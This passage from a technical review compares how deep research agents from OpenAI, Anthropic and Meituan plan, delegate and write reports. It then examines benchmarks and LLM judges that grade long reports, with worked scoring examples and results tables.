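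The runs were also expensive, and at launch OpenAI limited its Pro subscribers to 100 a month. OpenAI's *Apresentamos a deep research* (2025), the Portuguese edition of the launch post, lists the later changes. In April 2025 the company added a cheaper version based on its o4-mini model, which takes over when a user has no full runs left. The update of February 10, 2026 lets users restrict searches to trusted sites, follow a run's progress live, interrupt it, and add sources partway through. They can also connect the agent to other apps and to any data source that supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools.

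Restricting the sites partly addresses the problem with rumors, because the user chooses which publishers to trust. But a council member who allowed only government and utility sites might never learn about the idle desalination plant if only a local newspaper had covered it.

### Anthropic: a lead agent with subagents

Anthropic's engineers give a more detailed account of a commercial system, Claude's Research feature, in their post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025).

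A lead agent first plans how to research the question and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. The software cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, so a plan kept only in the window could have disappeared partway through the run. The lead agent then creates subagents, each a separate run of a model with its own instructions and context window, to investigate different parts of the question. The subagents search in parallel, assess the results, and report to the lead agent, which decides whether to create more subagents. When the lead agent has enough information, it writes the report. A citation agent then uses the report and the documents to work out where each citation belongs.

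Anthropic put much of its engineering effort into getting the lead agent to delegate sensibly. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The lead agent's instructions were also too short. When it asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

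The engineers also wrote rules of thumb for effort into the prompts, because the agents were bad at judging it for themselves:

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| A direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No figure given |

The model still has to judge when to stop researching. According to *Anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*, an outside summary of prompts that Anthropic has published, the lead agent should stop and write the report as soon as further research has diminishing returns.

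The subagents also solve most of the note-keeping problem, since the lead agent doesn't have to hold the pages they read. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's advice to developers, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent could therefore read summaries from 20 subagents in 40,000 tokens or fewer. But each subagent has to decide what matters without seeing what the others found. In the desalination example, a subagent studying costs might report the price of the idle plant's water and leave out the terms of its contract, which turned out to be more useful.

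In Anthropic's internal tests on research tasks, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The company says the advantage is largest on questions that split into independent parts. For example, the system found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

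The 90.2% improvement is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores. An increase from 20 to 38 points would be about 90%, and so would one from 50 to 95. The comparison also doesn't hold computing effort constant. Anthropic found that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as chats. If those averages held in the test, the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

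Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the extra tokens. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. With a single linear predictor, 80% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.89, far above the 0.14 that *LongSearchEval* found for any search behavior it recorded. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because *LongSearchEval* compared how different models searched, and Anthropic doesn't explain which runs or settings it analyzed. Anthropic's result doesn't establish a general rule, or show that the same holds for reports, since BrowseComp asks for short answers.

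Anthropic would probably reply that a single agent can't make good use of that many tokens because its context window fills up. This is a reasonable point, but it is weaker than it was in 2025 because software can now compress an agent's earlier context during the run, which lets a single agent keep going much longer. Li (2026), in *Reproducing Claude's Agentic Search Benchmark Scores*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, uses such compression along with a budget for each task. Li explains that these settings hardly matter in short conversations but become essential once an agent makes more than 30 tool calls over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Outside testers often get lower scores because they choose different settings. Anthropic's post doesn't compare several agents with one well-configured agent on the same token budget, which would settle the matter.

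Early versions searched one step at a time. In later versions, the lead agent started three to five subagents in parallel, and each subagent used several tools at once. These changes cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

Anthropic began its evaluation with only about 20 questions, which it considers enough to spot large effects early on. It later used an LLM judge to score hundreds of outputs on criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness and source quality. Human testers noticed that the agents kept choosing pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs, a problem the automated tests had missed. The engineers added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which they say helped. They don't report how often the citation agent's citations support the claims. This omission matters because an agent that adds citations to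 finished text may cite a page that is merely on the same subject.

In its post, Anthropic advises against this design when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work. Its guide for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*, repeats the 90.2% figure but suggests starting with a simple system, which costs less and is easier to debug.

### LongCat: a specification, then sections

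The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, published in September 2026, starts from three problems with agents that keep extending a single draft. Evidence, reasoning and text share a limited context window, and compressing them can discard a detail before its importance is clear. Early findings can steer all the later searches. And each time the agent rewrites the whole report, it regenerates passages that the new evidence didn't affect.

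Meituan's system tries to avoid these problems by doing its early revision on a plan, called a ResearchSpec, instead of on the report:

1. Three planners separately search the web, read some sources, and propose a structure.
2. A judge agent merges the proposals into one specification. For each section, it sets out the scope, the questions to answer, the cases to include, and some sources to start from.
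3. A critic searches for missing questions and cases, and a reviser adds them.
4. Researchers take one section each. They see the user's question and the full specification, do their own searches, and write a finished section with citations.
5. The software joins the sections in order without changing them.
6. A global editor reads the whole draft, looks for conflicts and repetition, and decides which section should keep the full treatment of a topic. Local editors then revise the individual sections.

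Each researcher agent writes about the sources it read, without passing a summary to a separate writer. The sections serve as the system's notes. Each researcher has its own context window, but the editors have to read the entire draft, which still limits the report's length.

The system usually stops when it reaches the end of its sequence of steps. A researcher agent can decide that its section is done, but it has a maximum number of tool rounds, which was 20 in one of the benchmark runs. In some experiments, a whole task could use at most 600 model calls, 500 searches and 500 page reads.

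The LongCat team traced one run in detail. The user had asked for a review of portfolio management, covering classical theories and newer AI-based methods. The merged plan had 19 sections. The critic flagged the omission of a 2017 paper called "Deep Portfolio Theory", and the reviser added a question about it, which led to a passage in the final report. Later, two researchers independently described the same well-known finding about stock returns. The global editor assigned the full discussion to one section, and a local editor shortened the other to a brief mention with a cross-reference to "S1.5", an internal label that did not appear in the finished report's headings.

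### Which parts of LongCat's design helped

Meituan tested the design by removing parts of it and scoring the results on DeepResearchBench II and ResearchRubrics, two benchmarks that grade reports against written criteria. The full system averaged 63.91. It scored 63.30 without editors and 62.07 with one researcher for the whole report. Simplifying the planning stage lowered the score most, to 59.56, but that test replaced three planners with one and also removed the judge and critic, leaving only the reviser, so it can't show which change mattered.

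A second experiment separated some of these steps. The team produced four versions of each plan and used the same researchers and editors to write a report from each. Coverage is the share of the grading criteria that the plan fully addressed before writing began. The last three columns are scores for the finished reports.

| Plan | Coverage of the criteria (%) | Explicit requirements | Implicit requirements | Report total |
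|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 53.76 | 84.34 | 82.21 | 81.67 |
| Three planners, merged | 60.47 | 89.09 | 87.11 | 85.13 |
| Merged, one round of criticism | 63.14 | 91.59 | 82.76 | 84.34 |
| Merged, two rounds of criticism | 62.48 | 90.91 | 87.99 | 84.89 |

Merging three plans improved the reports by about 3.5 points. The rounds of criticism then improved the plans, but the reports got no better and may have become slightly worse. The score for implicit requirements, things the user would expect without asking, fell by more than four points after one round and recovered after the second. Much of this change is probably noise, since criticism has no obvious way of causing it. The team graded each report only once, on development tasks it had already inspected.

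Another of the team's cases suggests why a better plan may not be enough. The user asked for a literature review on generative AI and the labor market. The critic added a study of GitHub Copilot to the plan, and the researcher reported its finding that programmers using the tool finished a task 55.8% faster. The final report had more than 121,000 characters but scored 11.43 out of 100. It concentrated on well-known studies of productivity and employment and missed others that the criteria required, including one that compared doctors' answers to patients with a chatbot's. The critic had added detail to the plan without detecting that its scope was too narrow.

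Extra editing also had mixed effects. Three rounds by an improved editor, which could see extracts from the sources, raised the average benchmark score from 70.89 to 72.19. An LLM judge preferred the edited versions for readability on ResearchRubrics and the unedited ones on DeepResearchBench II. One edit corrected the country and number of participants in a table of studies. Another made a report on basic income clearer but weakened the attribution of its figures, so the report lost more points than it gained. After editing, another report earned credit for facts that were mostly in the draft already, so some of the differences come from the judge.

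The largest effect came from adding the whole workflow. An earlier LongCat model averaged 47.04 on three benchmarks when it researched in a ReAct loop and wrote the report directly. The same model averaged 58.05 in the new workflow, and replacing it with the current model added another 4 points. The workflow comparison is better evidence than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, since the model and the search services stayed the same. However, the team doesn't claim that both versions used the same amount of computing, and a system with several planners, researchers and editors probably uses more. As with Anthropic's comparison, some of the gain may come from using more tokens.

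Meituan also compared the finished system with the deep research products in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The system came first on all three public benchmarks, beating the next best product by 0.30, 3.17 and 5.62 points. On Meituan's own benchmark it came second, scoring 76.04 to ChatGPT's 76.59 overall and 52.99 to 74.64 for presentation. The team acknowledges that the system's reports can be long, dense or repetitive. This may be partly because the system writes sections separately, though the team says it also prioritizes covering the requirements.

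### How much the programmer decides

Anthropic argues that nobody can plan the path of research in advance, because each discovery affects what to look for next. In a fixed pipeline, the programmer sets the order of the steps. For the desalination question, such a pipeline might search for cost, energy use and marine life, summarize ten pages on each, and join the summaries. It would handle those topics at a predictable price. When it reached the page about the idle plant, it could summarize the page but could not start a search about contracts.

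None of the three systems works like that, but they give the model different amounts of freedom. OpenAI's agent could search for contracts in its next step. In Anthropic's system, a subagent could look into contracts itself if they fell within its part of the question. Otherwise it would report the idle plant to the lead agent, which could create a new subagent to look into them. LongCat's system freezes the specification before the researchers start. The researcher that found the page could discuss contracts within the section on financing, but could not add a section or tell the other researchers what it had found.

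| | OpenAI | Anthropic | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model plans and replans as it goes | The lead agent plans, then assigns parts to subagents | Several agents write, merge and revise a specification |
| When sources exceed the context window | OpenAI doesn't explain this | The plan goes into memory, and subagents return condensed findings | Each researcher has its own window and hands over a finished section |
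| Stopping | The model decides | The lead agent decides, with guidance in its prompt | The run ends after the last stage, with a cap on each researcher |
| Writing | The trained model writes the report | The lead agent writes, and another agent adds citations | Researchers write sections, and editors revise them |
| New topics during the run | At any step | After the subagents report | Only within an existing section |

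LongCat's system is thus partly a fixed pipeline, with agents working inside its stages. Its 11-point gain over the free-running ReAct loop suggests that some fixed structure helps, or at least doesn't do much harm. The structure also makes the system easier to test, because developers can check a specification or a section separately. Anthropic's engineers found testing harder, because a small change to the lead agent could unpredictably alter the subagents' behavior.

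### Inspecting and correcting a run

Giving the model more freedom also makes it harder for a user to see what went wrong. Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Carnot*, object that deep research systems give the user no control over what happens between the question and the result. They imagine an analyst who asks for the main complaints about a company's products and gets back a polished paragraph reporting only minor ones. The analyst can't tell which documents the system used, or whether it left out an important source. To check, the analyst has to read the trace, if there is one, and redo parts of the work by hand, which defeats the purpose of automating it.

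Carnot's builders want users to have visibility, meaning they can inspect every prompt and intermediate result, and steerability, meaning they can step in at any point without losing completed work. The system first turns the question into a graph of operations, such as filtering reviews or grouping them by product. It then waits for the user to approve or change this plan before spending any more on the analysis. The user can open the plan as a notebook in which each cell is one operation, with a plain-language summary, the code or prompt behind it, and its input and output data.

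In the complaints example, the analyst runs the first few cells and sees that the filter checks only the star ratings, not what customers wrote. The analyst can edit that cell or ask for the change in a chat. Carnot then reruns the filter and whatever depends on it, reusing the results of earlier steps. Users can also set limits on cost and waiting time, and Carnot chooses cheaper methods to stay within them.

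Carnot is a demonstration, and Russo and colleagues report no measurements of whether it helps people catch errors. It works on files the user uploads, with web search planned for later, and doesn't guarantee that the plan is correct. Their description of commercial products relies on pages retrieved in July 2025, before OpenAI let users interrupt a run. Even at launch, OpenAI's agent listed its steps and sources. But a summary of the steps doesn't include everything the agent read and rejected, so much of the objection still applies.

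Editable plans, which Google has offered since 2024, let a user catch a misunderstood question or a missing topic before the agent has researched the wrong thing for 20 minutes. A council member who saw no mention of leaking pipes in the plan could add it. The user may also know things that no critic agent could find by searching, such as which options the council has already ruled out. But a better plan may not lead to a better report. In LongCat's experiment, merging three plans did improve the reports, but the critic's later additions improved the plans without improving the reports.

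A plan also can't reveal errors the agent makes later, such as misreading a cost estimate or skipping the best study on wastewater. Interrupting the run helps only if the user notices the mistake, and most people won't watch a 20-minute search that closely.

Carnot's approach would be harder to apply to open-ended research on the web. Carnot can identify which results a correction affects because its steps have defined inputs and outputs. In a 35-round web research run, however, an error in round 12 may have influenced every later search, and correcting it could mean repeating most of the work. LongCat's design might make corrections easier because no researcher depends on another's section. A system built this way could redo one section and the final editing without repeating the rest, although Meituan doesn't describe such a feature for users.

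## Benchmarks that grade whole reports

Most published scores for deep research come from benchmarks in which a language model grades the finished report. Developers of RAG systems can usually avoid this by checking answers against a key or the few passages the system retrieved.

For tool-calling agents, τ-bench's database check is cheap enough to repeat many times, and Yao and colleagues used repetition to measure consistency. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds on $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate, averaged over tasks, is

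$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent tries Mei Davis's return eight times and gets it right six times, its pass^1 is 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so its pass^4 is 0.21. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The low pass^8 is more worrying for a shop that handles thousands of returns.

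Open-ended reports have no answer key, so benchmark designers need a substitute. Their benchmarks differ mainly in where that substitute comes from.

### DeepResearch Bench: scoring against another report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from 96,147 questions that people had asked a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them into 22 topics. Experienced specialists then wrote 100 tasks in roughly the same proportions across those topics, half in Chinese and half in English.

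Their method for grading quality, RACE, works as follows:

1. An LLM judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the weights.
2. The judge writes criteria for this particular task under each of the four headings, again with weights.
3. It reads the report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
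4. The software combines the scores into a weighted total for each report, $S_{\text{tgt}}$ for the one under test and $S_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, and calculates

$$\text{RACE} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{tgt}}}{S_{\text{tgt}} + S_{\text{ref}}}$$

The reference is there because judges that scored reports in isolation tended to give all of them high marks.

In an invented example, the judge grades the comprehensiveness of the desalination report by giving alternatives to the plant a weight of 0.5, cost and energy 0.3, and marine life 0.2. If the report scores 6, 8 and 8 out of 10 on these, its comprehensiveness score is 7.

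| | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 7 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The RACE score is 7.0 divided by 14.5, or 48.3%. A report as good as the reference would get 50%, and a perfect one would get only 57.1%, so a gap of two points is larger than it looks. The references are reports that Gemini's research product wrote in April 2025, so averaging more than 50% roughly means beating that product.

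A separate method, FACT, checks citations. A judge extracts each statement with the web address it cites, merges duplicates, and decides whether the page's text supports the statement. If the desalination report had 55 distinct statement-address pairs and the pages supported 44 of them, its citation accuracy would be 80% and it would have 44 "effective citations". FACT ignores statements without a citation. It also doesn't check whether the page itself is correct, as the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* points out.

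In 2025, Gemini's product led on RACE with a score of 48.88, followed by OpenAI's with 46.98. Gemini's reports averaged 111 effective citations with 81% citation accuracy, while Perplexity's averaged 31 with 90% accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary model with a search tool, scored 40.67 on RACE, slightly more than xAI's Grok Deeper Search product, and had 94% citation accuracy.

To test RACE, Du and colleagues had three experts score reports from four agents on each of 50 Chinese tasks. When comparing two reports, RACE gave the higher score to the one the experts preferred 71.3% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time, and a judge prompted only for a score agreed with them 58.9% of the time. RACE's agreement with the experts fell to 66.6% without the reference and to 68.3% with fixed criteria. Removing all the weights lowered agreement by only 0.2 points, so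 the weighting step seems to do very little.

RACE's average scores for the agents had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts' averages, but there were only four agents, and the simple prompt reached 0.989. The result still suggests that a judge can rank clearly different systems over many tasks, even if its comparison of any one pair of reports is unreliable.

### Criteria from human experts

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that DeepResearch Bench is circular because language models wrote both the criteria and the reference reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that model-written criteria may not match how people choose between reports. Two later benchmarks instead use criteria that come from people.

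*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du et al., 2026) draws 9,430 criteria for 132 tasks, about 71 per task, from expert-written articles. A language model extracted the criteria, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. Each criterion covers one fact, inference or point of presentation, and a report either meets it or doesn't. The score is the share of criteria met, so there is no reference report and no built-in ceiling near 57. To stop systems from copying the original article, the benchmark blocks access to it and gives −1 on a criterion if the report's supporting sentence cites that article.

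A report can still lose points for differing from the article. If it cited a better study than the article does, it would get no credit for that under any criterion.

ResearchRubrics has 101 prompts on subjects ranging from business planning to consumer questions, with 2,593 criteria that people wrote from scratch. Three people worked on each prompt. They had technical backgrounds and knew the subject area, but were not necessarily specialists in it. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ between −5 and 5, with negative weights for errors. If $m_i$ is 1 when the report meets criterion $i$, 0.5 when it partly does and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

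$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Suppose the desalination question had four criteria. The report compares the plant with repairing pipes (weight 5), only partly explains its costs (3), and leaves out marine life (2). It also makes an error with a weight of −4. Its score is (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4) / 10, or 0.25, compared with 0.65 without the error. Penalizing errors makes sense for research reports, because one badly wrong claim can spoil a recommendation.

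In 2025, 45 to 50% of failures came from missing implicit requirements, such as mentioning a medical treatment's side effects, or from not combining information from several sources. The best system at the time, Gemini's, scored 67.7%.

The LongCat team ran the three main products on these benchmarks in September 2026:

| | LongCat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | 55.25 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 50.21 |
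| DeepResearch Bench II | 51.35 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 46.72 |
| ResearchRubrics | 79.83 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 64.92 |

The team behind one of the competing systems produced this table, and not every system has a score for every task. Claude's ResearchRubrics result came from an outside source that the team couldn't check. Other systems score even higher on two of the three benchmarks. The top score on the official DeepResearch Bench leaderboard was 55.99 on September 14, and Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses 130 tasks, shows 56.1%.

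On DeepResearch Bench II, all four systems scored between 81 and 87 for presentation but only between 42 and 46 for recalling information, a gap that the averages don't show. The reports look professional but miss more than half of the facts that the experts included, and a reader who doesn't know the subject would have trouble noticing the omissions.

### DRBench Pro: how much of a subject a report covers

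*DRBench Pro*, published in October 2026, measures coverage alone. Its criteria come from the links between Wikipedia articles:

1. The researchers choose two starting articles in each of 24 subject areas. "Roguelike", a genre of video game, is one of the two for games.
2. A program follows links outward for up to three steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 selects which to keep. It keeps 50 from the starting article and at most five from each later one. The result is a knowledge tree of roughly 1,500 articles.
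3. Claude selects three separate groups of ten branches from each tree. A branch is an article one step from the start, together with everything beyond it. Each group becomes one case, which makes 144 cases.
4. From each group, Claude writes a research question that avoids listing the articles, and one criterion for every link. There are 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per case.

For example, one question is about the origins of roguelikes and how old hardware and tabletop games shaped them. One chain in its tree runs from roguelikes to the 1980 game Rogue, then to permadeath (the rule that a dead character stays dead), and then to "save scumming", in which players get around the rule by restoring a saved game. To meet the chain's three criteria, a report has to state that Rogue gave the genre its name, that Rogue has permadeath, and that players get around permadeath by save scumming. OpenAI's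 o3 Deep Research met all three.

The software calculates two scores from the ends of the branches inward. Let $x(v)$ be 1 if the report states the link that leads to article $v$, and 0 otherwise. For the last article in a chain, breadth $B$ and depth $D$ both equal $x$. For earlier ones,

$$B(v) = 0.6\,x(v) + 0.4\,\bar{B}(v)$$

$$D(v) = 0.25\,x(v) + 0.75\,d(v)\,\big[0.75 + 0.25\,x(v)\big]$$

Here $\bar{B}(v)$ is the plain average of the breadth scores one step further out, and $d(v)$ is a weighted average of the depth scores there. The best depth score gets full weight, the second best gets half, the third a quarter, and so on. The bracket reduces the credit for distant facts when the report skips the link that connects them.

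Two hypothetical reports on the roguelike chain would each get two out of three on a simple count of links, but their breadth and depth scores differ. The report that states only the first and second links gets 0.84 for breadth and 0.44 for depth. The one that states only the first and third gets 0.76 for breadth and 0.67 for depth.

For the whole case, breadth is the plain average over the ten branches, while depth again gives each branch half the weight of the next better one. The best branch gets about half of the total weight, and the best three get 88%. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, $\sqrt{BD}$, which is low if either score is low. Three experts rated 72 reports on 12 cases, and their rankings matched overall coverage (rank correlation 0.75, where 1 would mean identical order) much better than a simple count of criteria (0.51).

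The researchers tested 16 systems in three groups. The first group is research products, which are complete systems for long investigations. In the second, the native-search group, a general model uses its provider's search tool while it writes. In the third, each model follows the researchers' own workflow with the same tools and limits.

| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
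| *Research products* | | | | |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 35.16 | 29.33 | 43.37 | 4,076 |
| *Models with native search* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 | 1,523 |
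| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.76 | 40.86 | 50.24 | 3,049 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 | 3,091 |
| *Models in the shared workflow* | | | | |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 | 2,302 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.34 | 44.34 | 47.55 | 1,995 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.34 | 44.61 | 47.09 | 1,599 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.63 | 41.42 | 45.04 | 1,477 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.22 | 36.96 | 43.03 | 1,380 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.10 | 35.37 | 37.94 | 859 |
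| Gemma 4 31B | 32.00 | 30.43 | 34.82 | 630 |

Claude's 57% doesn't mean its reports lacked 43% of what a user would need, because about 80% of the criteria are three links from the topic. Someone curious about the origins of roguelikes, for example, probably doesn't need to know about save scumming. The benchmark also doesn't check whether the rest of the report is true, whether the citations support it, or whether the argument makes sense.

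The agents had retrieved some of the material missing from their reports. On 24 cases, the researchers applied the same criteria to the pages that the seven workflow models had retrieved. The finished reports did not fully cover 47% of the criteria that those pages fully covered. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the material covered by those pages when it was one link from the topic, but only 46% when it was three links away. Leaving out remote facts is partly good editing, but these omissions show that low coverage is often not a search problem.

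More searching didn't reliably help, either. For a history of the Horn & Hardart automat restaurants, GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 pages, wrote 2,214 words and scored 29.19. DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43 pages, wrote 1,372 words and scored 45.54.

Because Claude Opus 4.8 built the benchmark, it might favor what Claude models tend to emphasize. The researchers rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Some of the original lead may well come from the choice of builder, but ten cases are too few to be sure.

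### Research products and models with search

Claude Opus 5 with a search tool beat o3 Deep Research by 7.6 points, and Grok 4.5 beat it by 1.5. If "deep research agent" meant only products with that name, these results would make it hard to argue that such agents cover a subject better than a strong model that can search.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the product's underlying model is much older. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol with native search scored 47.80, slightly below o3 Deep Research, so the older system's research training may still help. Perplexity's research product scored 1.3 points higher than its Sonar Reasoning Pro, and its reports were almost three times as long. Qwen's product scored 1.4 points lower than Qwen3.8 Max with native search.

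All three gaps are under two points, and the choice of cases alone can move a score by about that much. In samples of 144 cases drawn from a larger set of 720, about 3% of the scores differed from the full result by more than two points. The pairs also use different models, so these comparisons are weak evidence that the product label predicts coverage.

A better explanation is that native search has become a form of deep research. Claude's reports were almost exactly as long as o3 Deep Research's. If Claude also decides what to search for next as it reads, it meets most definitions of a deep research agent, and the two differ in how they are presented as products. DRBench Pro can't confirm this because it has complete search records only for the seven models in the shared workflow. It also didn't test ChatGPT's research product running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have shown what the product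 adds to the model.

### Qwen3.8 Max in two settings

DRBench Pro comes closest to such a test with Qwen3.8 Max, which scored 36.53 with native search and 47.94 in the shared workflow. The workflow reports scored 15.5 points higher on breadth and 6.3 points higher on depth, even though they were about a quarter shorter. In the workflow, the model made an average of 10 searches and opened an average of 30 pages per case.

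The workflow may not account for all 11.4 points, because the corpus changed too. The workflow searches only a July 2026 copy of English Wikipedia, and the criteria come from Wikipedia articles and the links between them. An agent that can read nothing else is bound to come across those articles and follow those links. An agent on the open web might instead read a museum's history of the automat or a developer's memoir, and write a good report that meets fewer of the criteria.

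A system that searches beyond Wikipedia can also do well. The researchers ran LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source workflow that searches the web, with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 24 cases it scored 57.11, compared with 45.43 for the same model in the Wikipedia workflow. But it made 134 searches per case instead of 10 and wrote 7,130 words instead of 1,437, so the two runs differ in the amount of work as well as the corpus.

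The workflow itself therefore probably improves Qwen's score, but by less than 11.4 points. Running the same workflow on the open web with the same limits would give a much better estimate.

### How far to trust the judges

All of these scores depend on an LLM judge, and experts often disagree about which report is better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with any one person 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) tested its judge on the harder task of ranking three reports. The judge matched the experts' order exactly in 61% of cases, compared with 17% by chance.

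Judges therefore seem about as good as a single expert at choosing between reports, though that is a low standard. Their agreement with experts on one benchmark evidently doesn't carry over to another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on reports from DeepResearch Bench and on 640 new ones. With written criteria, DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the experts on 72% of comparisons in the first set and 57% in the second. GPT-5.2 matched them on 71% and 44%. Guessing would score below 50%, because a judge gets no credit for choosing a winner when the experts called a tie, but the drop is still large.

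In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), people approved 97.5% of a judge's scores as "reasonable", but they had seen the score and the judge's explanation before deciding. Accepting someone's reasoning is easier than arriving at the same score independently, so this method can produce much higher agreement figures.

Judges are better at checking specific facts than at applying criteria that call for interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on DRBench Pro's criteria matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.89, averaged over the two possible verdicts. On ResearchRubrics, whose criteria often call for more interpretation, it scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Allowing a "partly met" verdict lowered the score to about 0.56. Adding brief examples to the ResearchRubrics criteria raised the score a little, while having a language model expand their wording lowered it by about 20 points.

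*Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges on 931 criteria for questions about AI research. The judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% of verdicts about depth or listing items. This disagreement is a problem for grading reports that have to weigh options.

Agreement percentages can make a judge look more reliable than it is. If most reports meet most criteria, two judges who say "met" almost every time will often agree by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on general tasks and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance. *Autorubric*'s two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but their corrected score was 0.53, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

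In ResearchRubrics, longer reports by Gemini and ChatGPT scored somewhat higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28. *DEER* (2025) found almost no relation between length and quality across 800 reports. The results may differ because a longer report has more chances to meet items on a checklist, while *DEER* used ratings of overall quality. *Reliability without Validity* also found very little direct preference for wordy answers, unlike studies from 2023.

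DRBench Pro grades reports against a checklist, and ranking its seven workflow models by score gives almost the same order as ranking them by report length. DRBench Pro reran 24 cases with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's score fell from 49.11 to 43.31, while Gemma 4, which had to write more than usual, rose from 32.09 to 34.01. The gap between them shrank from 17 points to 9, so length explains a good part of the difference between these models, but far from all of it. Length explains less across systems, since Grok 4.5 beat Perplexity's research product with a fifth of the words.

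Du and colleagues remove citation formatting before grading because long or complicated citations can affect the judge. When they swapped the positions of the report and the reference, RACE's agreement with experts fell from 71.3% to 69.6%. Chen and colleagues kept the tables, figures and layout in their new reports. This might be one reason the judges did worse on them, but the tasks and the systems that wrote the reports also differed. Grading the same report in several styles would better isolate the effect of style.

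**Choice of judge.** Judges can also score reports too high. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a judge gave reports an average of 4.48 out of 5, while human raters gave them 4.04. Inflated scores don't change a ranking if every system gains equally, but they make the absolute scores hard to interpret. In *Autorubric*, OpenAI's research product scored 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges scored Gemini's product higher than OpenAI's, but the difference was statistically significant only with Claude.

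Changing the judge on DeepResearch Bench had a smaller effect. With GPT-5.5 in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the four products from 2025 each scored about a point higher and stayed in the same order. But that shift is more than three times LongCat's lead over ChatGPT on the benchmark, so the lead is weak evidence that LongCat writes better reports.

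## The same model as RAG, as an agent and as a trained researcher

LongCat's 0.30-point lead on DeepResearch Bench would be hard to interpret even with a perfect judge, because the competing products also run on different models. LongCat's test of its own workflow and DRBench Pro's test of Qwen3.8 Max both removed that difference by using the same backbone model throughout. The more structured workflow did better in both tests, but neither included plain RAG.

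Other experiments do include it. They mostly use small open-weight models, and in some of them, letting a model search repeatedly made its answers worse.

### STORM and the outline

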